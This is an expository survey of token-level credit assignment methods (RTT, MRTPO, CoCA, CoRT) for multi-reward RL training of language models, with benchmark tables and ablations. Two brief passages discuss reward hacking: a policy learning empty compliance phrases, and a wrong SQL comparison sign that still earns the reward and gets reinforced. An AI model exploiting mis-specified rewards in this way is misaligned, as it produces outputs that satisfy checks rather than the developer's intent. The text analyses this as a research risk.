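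RTT's appendix gives the formula for normalising across responses without any safeguard against a tiny standard deviation, and doesn't discuss this case. Training code often adds a small constant to the standard deviation, but that would hardly help. ServiceNow's *Utils*, from a library for training agents, adds 0.0001, which would only lower the +2 to +1.8. It would be better to ignore any requirement whose relevance barely varies, and the response-level term would still reward the policy for meeting it.

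### Results on three models

The RTT team trained three models for 500 steps, with eight responses per prompt. The table shows the share of test prompts for which the response met every requirement. All the trained models in the table used the all-or-nothing reward.

| Model | Training | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 83.4% | 31.0% | 56.1% | 44.3% |
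| Qwen3-4B | Response-level advantage | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | RTT | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 69.7% | 25.9% | 51.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Response-level advantage | 79.7% | 32.0% | 69.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RTT | 82.3% | 32.3% | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 70.6% | 21.8% | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Response-level advantage | 76.2% | 24.2% | 66.8% | 35.3% |
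| Llama3.2-3B | RTT | 79.5% | 26.2% | 68.6% | 38.0% |

RTT's gains over the response-level advantage range from 0.2 to 3.3 points here, and some are small compared with the variation between training runs. When Zhai and colleagues repeated their own training runs on the same two Qwen models, the scores had standard deviations of 1.0 to 2.6 points on IFBench and 0.2 to 1.3 on IFEval. By that measure, RTT's gains of 1.7 and 0.3 points on IFBench could be chance, but its gains of 2.2 and 2.6 points on IFEval probably aren't.

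The consistency of the results is more convincing. RTT scored higher than its matching baseline in all 42 comparisons, which cover both response-level rewards and measures that give partial credit.

The experiments don't show how much of RTT's gain comes from finding the right tokens, because RTT also keeps the requirements separate and neither baseline does. GDPO keeps them separate too, so comparing RTT with GDPO would help isolate the effect of finding the right tokens.

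Tests outside instruction following gave mixed results. After training with RTT, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 87.2% to 91.8% on MATH-500 but fell from 69.6% to 66.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The results don't include scores on these tests for the models trained with a response-level advantage, so either change could come from reinforcement learning in general.

### Random weights

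To check whether the relevance model's choices mattered, the RTT team replaced its output with a random number between 0 and 1 for each token. They also trained a relevance model on simpler labels, from an annotating model that had only been told to copy out the most relevant passages. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
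| Random | 70.4% | 33.0% | 61.8% | 46.5% |
| Uniform | 83.0% | 33.0% | 74.3% | 47.3% |
| Relevance model, simpler labels | 85.0% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 46.2% |
| Relevance model, full labels | 85.2% | 34.7% | 76.8% | 47.5% |

Random weights left the model 13 points below its untrained score on IFEval, but did no better or worse than uniform weights on IFBench. The IFEval drop shows that badly placed weights can do harm. The evidence for a trained relevance model is the much smaller gap between scores with its weights and scores with uniform ones.

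In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test on Qwen3-8B. Their method finds relevant tokens without a separately trained model. They computed the token weights as usual, then shuffled them among the positions in each response, which kept the same set of advantages but attached them to the wrong tokens. The average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks was 64.5% with the weights in their original positions, 60.3% with uniform weights and 53.1% with shuffled weights. Before this training, the model scored 55.3%.

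The harm from shuffling is surprisingly large. Shuffled weights average out to uniform ones over many shuffles, so before clipping, the expected update is the same as with uniform weights. Shuffling should therefore mainly add noise, as misplaced credit does in the plain policy gradient, and in these runs the noise was apparently enough to cancel all the benefit of training.

### Stability, token weight and compute

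Training stability differed most clearly for the Llama model rewarded for the share of requirements met. Without the token term, its accuracy during training fell sharply, and its output became more random and drifted further from the starting model. It finished at 68.2% on IFEval, below the 70.6% it scored before training. With RTT and the same response-level reward, training remained stable and the model reached 74.5%.

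The RTT team suggest that the token term helped by making it clearer which words the reward was for. But the same model also reached 76.2% with the all-or-nothing reward and no token term, so changing the response-level reward was also enough to avoid the decline. The instability is therefore evidence about only one combination of model and reward.

Too much weight on the token term reduces quality. The RTT team kept α at 1 and tried values of β from 0 to 1 on Qwen3-4B. The average score over three benchmarks peaked at β = 0.5 and then declined, although it stayed close to or above the score without the token term. They attribute the decline to training overcorrecting individual words, because a large β lets differences within a response outweigh the comparison between responses. Magnified noise from requirements with nearly constant relevance may also contribute. They tested β on benchmarks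 that also appear in the main results, which may make 0.5 look slightly better than it is.

Running the relevance model takes little compute compared with generating responses. For Qwen3-4B, 500 steps took 1,511 GPU hours with RTT and 1,393 without it, an increase of 8.5%. Generating responses took 77% of the time with RTT, while the relevance model only had to read them. The added compute should rise with the number of requirements, because the relevance model reads them one at a time.

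These figures exclude annotating the examples and training the relevance model. Zhu and colleagues object to separately trained relevance models partly because they think this extra supervision makes the approach harder to scale.

### Errors from the annotating model

A relevance model learns the annotating model's mistakes along with its correct labels, and the ablation shows that label quality matters. With the simpler labels, the policy scored almost as well on IFEval as it did with the full labels, but it scored lower on IFBench and AdvancedIF than it did with uniform weights. Under the simpler instructions, the annotating model had to mark specific passages even when a requirement seemed to apply to the whole response. For requirements such as tone, this probably concentrated credit on a few words.

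Having people check the labels would show how common the errors are. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to mark the relevant words in 1,000 pairs of requirements and responses, then reviewed 200 of the pairs by hand. They used these labels only to evaluate their method. Errors are more serious in RTT, where the labels determine which tokens the update rewards.

The relevance model may also become less accurate as training goes on. It learns from a fixed set of responses, many written by much larger models, but then has to mark tokens in the responses of a policy whose writing keeps changing. If it wrongly marks phrases that only claim compliance, such as "as you requested", the policy could learn to write them more often. The verifier limits this risk, since training reinforces the phrase only when the response meets the requirement.

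Even perfect labels would mark only the words that express a requirement. If the first paragraph of a story sets up the closing question, RTT credits that paragraph for the question only through the response-level term.

*V-Rubrics* (2026), on training models to describe images faithfully, takes a different approach to both problems. The verifier that scores a requirement also quotes the sentence it based the score on, where it can, so no separate relevance model is needed. Credit for the requirement can then also go to text before the quoted sentence. The paper calls this a coarse heuristic, since early tokens may receive credit for several later requirements whether or not those tokens influenced them.

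## Can the model itself show which tokens a reward depends on?

Zhai and colleagues use the policy that wrote the response to identify which tokens are relevant to each reward, so they don't need a separately trained relevance model or the labels to train it. A verifier usually checks a response against some information, such as a reference answer or a requirement. Their method, MRTPO (Multi-Reward-to-Token Policy Optimization, October 2026), adds this information to the prompt and counts a token as relevant to that verifier's reward if the policy's prediction at that token changes.

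The approach grew out of on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has a reference solution in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) still compared the two sets of predictions but used the comparison only to weight tokens, so the reward still determined whether the update raised or lowered a token's probability. That method distributes one advantage per response across the tokens, while MRTPO makes a separate comparison for each reward.

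### Replaying a response

MRTPO samples responses, scores them and normalises each reward within the group, as GDPO does. It then adds three steps:

1. Write each verifier's information as a block of text. For database queries, one block states the required format, one gives the error message from the database software, and one gives the reference query.
2. Build one prompt that contains all the blocks. For each reward, build another that leaves out only that reward's block.
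3. Feed the finished response through the policy after each prompt, and record the probabilities of all possible next tokens at every position. The policy generates no new text.

In one of the paper's examples, the policy's query called the "phone" table "telefone". Removing the error message changed the predictions mostly at "telefone". Removing the reference query changed them mostly at the selected column and at the condition that joins two tables.

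Adding one block to the bare prompt would be simpler, but some of the change in predictions could then come just from having extra text. Leaving one block out reduces this problem but works less well when blocks contain the same information. The error message and the reference query both contain the table name "phone", so removing only the error message could have had little effect.

In instruction following, the prompt already contains the requirements, so the full prompt is the original one, and each comparison prompt omits one requirement.

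### From changed predictions to token weights

Let p be the policy's prediction at position t with reward k's block in the prompt, p′ the prediction without it, and m the average of the two. The relevance of the token is the Jensen–Shannon distance between p and p′, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$q_{k,t}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v p'(v)\ln\frac{p'(v)}{m(v)}\right)}$$

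The sums run over every token v in the vocabulary. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. If the probabilities change to 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.73. If they change to 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.12. The larger change counts about six times as much as the smaller one. Without the square root, it would count 37 times as much, and a few tokens could receive most of the credit.

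The weight of a token compares its relevance with the response's average relevance:

$$w_{k,t}=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}$$

β is the share of the advantage that follows relevance, and Zhai and colleagues set it to 0.5. A token with three times the average relevance then has a weight of 2, an irrelevant token has a weight of 0.5, and the average weight over the response stays at 1.

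MRTPO multiplies each reward's advantage by its own weights and adds the results at each token. Suppose a response has an advantage of +1 for format and −1 for returning the right result:

| Token | Format weight | Result weight | GDPO | MRTPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required tag | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Wrong column | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Filler | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With GDPO the two rewards cancel everywhere, so the response provides no signal. MRTPO reinforces the tag and discourages the wrong column.

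Two safeguards limit the redistribution. The first gradually raises β from 0 to 0.5 over the first ten training steps, along an S-shaped curve that reaches 0.25 at step 5. The second is a cap for cases where several rewards concentrate on the same tokens. The training code splits each token's advantage into the uniform GDPO part and the part that redistribution adds or removes. If the second part has a larger root mean square over the batch than the first, the code scales the second part down until they match. If it is twice as large, for example, a weight of 2 becomes 1.5 and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.75.

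### Less noise, with some bias

In the earlier example, a token that affected only one of ten rewards needed about 640 rollouts when all ten applied to it and 64 when only the relevant one did. If MRTPO gave the relevant reward a weight of 2 and each of the others 0.5, the signal would double and the variance would fall from 10σ² to 6.25σ², so about 100 rollouts would be enough. MRTPO doesn't reduce the number of rollouts needed for a token with average relevance to every reward.

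With unequal weights, the update also no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about a similar single-reward method in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*.

Spreading half of each advantage evenly limits the harm when a token influences a reward but has no measured relevance to it. In the earlier example of a policy choosing between two plans for a program, sharing both rewards gave a push of 0.075 towards the better plan, while withholding the test reward gave a push of 0.05 towards the worse one. If MRTPO assigns the plan no relevance to the test reward and spreads the brevity reward evenly, the push is 0.0125 towards the better plan. With β above 0.6, the push would be towards the worse plan.

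### One replay for the whole rubric

*CoRT*, a method from July 2026, also replays responses, but it removes the whole rubric from the prompt at once. It compares each response token's log-probability with and without the rubric, turns the differences into positive weights, and multiplies the response's single GRPO advantage by them. This takes one extra scoring pass through the policy, however many requirements there are.

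But CoRT's token weights, like Video-FLAIR's, can't change the sign of the combined advantage, so they can't separate conflicting rewards. In the table above, the two rewards cancel, so CoRT would give no signal at any token.

*CoRT* reports an average gain of 4.4 percentage points over GRPO. But in instruction-following runs by Zhai and colleagues, the method averaged 0.3 and 0.2 points below GRPO on the two models. In runs by Zhu and colleagues on medical and scientific questions, it averaged 0.4 points above GRPO.

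### Results compared with GDPO

MRTPO and GDPO start from the same normalised rewards, so comparing them tests the effect of where each method assigns credit. The table shows averages and standard deviations over training runs, in percent. Zhai and colleagues list three runs for text-to-SQL (writing database queries) and five for the other tasks.

| Test | Model | GDPO | MRTPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
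| Text-to-SQL, six benchmarks | 3B | 67.3 ± 1.7 | 68.6 ± 0.2 |
| Text-to-SQL, six benchmarks | 7B | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 73.2 ± 0.2 |
| IFBench | 4B | 36.4 ± 1.6 | 38.8 ± 1.5 |
| IFBench | 7B | 35.7 ± 2.6 | 38.9 ± 2.0 |
| Instruction following, all measures | 4B | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 62.5 ± 0.3 |
| Instruction following, all measures | 7B | 56.7 ± 0.8 | 57.4 ± 0.6 |
| Tool calling, synthetic cases | 1.5B | 79.3 ± 1.7 | 80.1 ± 1.0 |
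| Tool calling, user-contributed cases | 1.5B | 67.1 ± 2.4 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Tool calling, synthetic cases | 3B | 82.4 ± 0.5 | 82.6 ± 1.2 |
| Tool calling, user-contributed cases | 3B | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 69.6 ± 0.7 |

MRTPO is ahead in every row, but only its text-to-SQL gain at 7 billion parameters is far larger than the variation between runs. At 3 billion parameters, the gain of 1.3 points is smaller than the standard deviation of GDPO's runs. On IFBench, which tests kinds of requirement absent from training, the gains of 2.4 and 3.2 points are each a little over two standard errors.

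MRTPO did worse than GDPO on some individual benchmarks. On MulDimIF, another instruction-following test, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 53.5% with MRTPO and 55.3% with GDPO. Summed GRPO also did better than MRTPO on this test. On BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark with the lowest scores, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 46.3% with MRTPO and 47.1% with GDPO. In tool calling, the 3-billion-parameter model scored up to 0.5 points lower with MRTPO than with GDPO on three of the four kinds of synthetic case.

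Zhai and colleagues write that the gain grows with the number of rewards, which is lowest in tool calling and highest in instruction following. This follows from the noise argument, but the results support it only if instruction following is measured by IFBench alone. Averaged over all the instruction-following measures, the gains were 1.2 and 0.7 points, smaller than the 1.3 and 1.6 points in text-to-SQL.

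Combining MRTPO with SAW's reward weights raised average text-to-SQL accuracy by another 0.4 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. OPSD scored 59.0% and 71.5% on the same benchmarks and trailed MRTPO on every one, even though its teacher had complete worked solutions. The policy evidently benefited more from using the extra information to assign rewards to tokens than from imitating a teacher that had it.

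### Faster learning

In the paper's tool-calling experiment, after ten training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used the right format on 97% of test cases with MRTPO and on 2% with GDPO.

That gap was measured at one point while the format reward was rising steeply. The median run reached a format reward of 0.8 after 13 steps with MRTPO and 19 with GDPO, a lead of about six steps out of 100. This is still a real improvement, probably because the verifier for this reward checks only a few tags, and uniform credit gives those tags a small share of the advantage. In a similar run with the 3-billion-parameter model, the tags around the reasoning had three times the average relevance to the format reward, which corresponds to a weight of 2.

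The leads were longer on the other tasks. In text-to-SQL, the 7-billion-parameter model passed GDPO's final accuracy at step 60 of 100. In instruction following, the 4-billion-parameter model passed the final IFBench score of every other method at step 200 of 300.

Each MRTPO step takes 10% to 20% longer than a GDPO step on the same hardware. Even with the longer steps, the text-to-SQL run matched GDPO's final accuracy in 66% to 72% of the time GDPO took. The steps aren't slower still because MRTPO had to replay only 12% to 21% of all pairs of a response and a reward. It can skip any reward that doesn't vary within a group, since the advantage is then zero and there is nothing to distribute.

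Responses also became shorter. In text-to-SQL with the 3-billion-parameter model, they were 40% shorter than with GDPO. Zhai and colleagues say this is because reasoning that doesn't affect the query gets less credit when the query is right.

### Does the placement matter?

To separate the placement of the weights from their sizes, Zhai and colleagues shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response. They also tried a single replay that removed all the verifiers' information together and applied one set of weights to the summed advantage. These are the average text-to-SQL scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

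| Token weights | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Uniform (GDPO) | 71.6% |
| Shuffled | 71.0% |
| One set from a shared replay | 72.6% |
| One set per reward (MRTPO) | 73.2% |

Shuffling the weights removed the whole gain, so the gain depends on which tokens get which weights. The shared replay kept 1.0 of the 1.6 points, so most of the benefit in this task came from finding tokens that mattered to some reward. Separating the rewards added the other 0.6 points, but that figure is uncertain because the paper gives no spread for the two altered versions.

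Shuffled weights did much less harm in MRTPO than in Zhu and colleagues' method, where they lowered performance by seven points compared with uniform weights. MRTPO's limits on redistribution probably explain at least part of the difference.

The exact value of β seems to matter less. With one text-to-SQL run per setting, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.6% with β at 0.25, 73.4% at 0.5 and 72.8% at 0.75. In instruction following, the average was highest at 0.5.

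### Where the relevance falls

Instruction following offers a direct check, because the program that verifies a requirement often reads a known part of the response. Zhai and colleagues replayed 192 responses from each of two models and measured how much of each requirement's relevance fell on that part. For the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Requirement | Share of relevance | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
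| End with a given phrase | 39.6% | 4.4% |
| Include a title | 24.5% | 3.2% |
| Use given keywords | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| Use bullet points | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| All satisfied requirements | 27.6% | 10.1% |
| All broken requirements | 17.7% | 9.5% |

The closing phrase has about nine times the average relevance, which gives it a weight of 5 before the cap. Replay gives bullet points close to average relevance, but they fill most of the response anyway. More than 70% of the relevance to satisfied requirements falls outside the part that the program reads. Some of that relevance may be appropriate, since earlier sentences can prepare for the required text, but this check can't distinguish useful preparation from noise.

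Replay can also locate omissions, which RTT's labels don't mark. If a response should be in quotation marks but isn't, the requirement changes the prediction most at the first token, where the policy should have written the opening mark. The penalty then falls mainly on the token the policy wrote instead. Replay should also locate where the policy avoided a forbidden word, because the requirement changes predictions where that word was likely.

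But if the policy would never have written the word, the requirement barely changes any prediction, so dividing by the tiny average relevance magnifies small differences, as RTT's normalisation does. A token with a relevance of 0.003 in a response that averages 0.001 gets a weight of 2. Such errors are less harmful than in RTT because the weights can't reverse the sign of a reward's advantage.

### Rewards from a judging model

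Zhai and colleagues used only rewards that a program can check. Zhu and colleagues tested a similar idea on open-ended medical and scientific questions, where a language model judges each criterion. Their method, CoCA, adds one criterion to the prompt and compares the predictions made with and without it. To save time, it does this only for the two criteria that contribute most to a response's advantage, and spreads the contributions of the others evenly across its tokens.

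On the 8-billion-parameter model, CoCA scored 4.2 points higher than uniform weights, far more than the standard deviation of about 0.2 points between training runs. The gain was 4.1 points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.3 on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Some of the gains were on multiple-choice exams, so the policy did not just learn to mention more of the judge's criteria.

Separating the criteria mattered more here than in MRTPO's text-to-SQL test. When Zhu and colleagues averaged the weights over the selected criteria and applied them to the combined advantage, the average score fell by 2.8 points to 61.7%, leaving only a third of the gain. Basing the weights on a different measure, the change in the written token's log-probability, lowered the score to 54.2%, below the model's score before training.

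The extra passes made each training step only 3.8% longer, mainly because generating and judging the responses already took most of the time. The words that GPT-6 Astra marked had a higher average relevance than the rest in 98.8% of criterion-response pairs. Their average was at least twice as high in 47% of the medical pairs and 62% of the scientific ones. CoCA therefore identifies the right part of a response more reliably than the particular words.

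### Does a changed prediction mean that the token mattered?

Replay measures how much a piece of information changes the policy's prediction, but credit assignment requires knowing how much a different token would have changed the reward. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* that researchers have to test whether the two quantities agree.

A token's relevance can differ from its effect on the reward in both directions. A reference solution may make the policy more likely to write "therefore" instead of "so", which gives the word high relevance although the choice doesn't affect the answer. If the policy would make the same mistake even with the reference in its prompt, the mistake has low relevance although it lost the reward.

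Nguyen and colleagues scored each token by comparing its log-probability under a helpful explanation and a misleading one, with mixed results. On AIME problems, with a 20-billion-parameter model, a response's average score distinguished right solutions from wrong ones no better than chance. Five ways of using the scores in training gave accuracies between 24% and 34%, while GRPO on the outcome alone reached 64%. On biology questions, with an 8-billion-parameter model and the correct answer as the extra information, similar scores separated right from wrong well, and training improved accuracy.

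These scores had their own sign, whereas MRTPO uses only the size of the change and takes the direction from the reward. It therefore doesn't need the scores to distinguish right from wrong, but it does need large changes to occur at tokens that matter. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) found evidence against this for long mathematical reasoning.

They replayed 400 solutions after telling the model either that the solution was correct and brilliant or that it was wrong and terrible. Interchangeable words such as "But", "So" and "Wait" changed most, while digits and mathematical symbols hardly changed. Of the tokens that changed noticeably under both messages, more than 91% moved in the same direction. Replacing the messages with correct and incorrect reference solutions led to the same conclusions.

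He, Wu and Wang therefore gave the most sensitive tokens up to 20% less credit before rescaling, which is the opposite of what MRTPO does. Compared with GRPO, this raised average accuracy over five sets of competition problems from 49.0% to 53.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 71.2% to 73.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one. The result is hard to interpret because giving those tokens slightly more credit also improved on GRPO. Large reductions made training collapse.

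The findings may differ because they involve different kinds of information. Information about a required closing phrase or a missing table points to particular words, and the replay finds them. A verdict on a long solution doesn't show where it went wrong. MRTPO's three tasks mostly involve the first kind, so its results may not carry over to long mathematical proofs or solutions.

Error messages pose a further problem because they depend on the response that the method is scoring. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such feedback can make the score reflect how well a text agrees with its own description. The message about "telefone" identifies the right word, but database software often reports an error at a later point in the query than its source. For example, if a query has an extra comma before "FROM", SQLite reports a syntax error near "FROM". The policy may then treat "FROM" as the relevant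 token, although the comma caused the failure.

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* comes closer to measuring cause and effect. It alters tokens and measures how much the final answer changes, or approximates this change from gradients in a single backward pass. VinePPO estimates the effect on the reward itself by resampling continuations, but this requires generating far more new text than a replay.

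### What replay can't locate, and what it may reinforce

MRTPO can redistribute a reward only if the verifier's information can be put in the prompt as text and changes the policy's predictions. Zhai and colleagues give response length as an example of a reward that doesn't qualify. The length advantage stays uniform across tokens, as in GDPO, so the length reward keeps its full weight on tokens where other rewards may have only half of theirs.

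The evidence is also limited by model size. The MRTPO experiments use models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the CoCA experiments go up to 8 billion. A larger model might use the extra information more precisely, or its predictions might already be so confident that the information barely changes them.

Zhai and colleagues also warn that more efficient training makes it easier to optimise a reward that doesn't match what the developer wants. One of their examples shows how replay could make this worse. A query tests for values of at least 30 when it should test for values above 30. If the database contains no value of exactly 30, the query returns the right rows and gets the reward. The reference query differs from the response at the comparison sign, so relevance is likely to be high there. Since the advantage is now positive, MRTPO would reinforce the wrong sign more strongly than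 most of the correct query around it.
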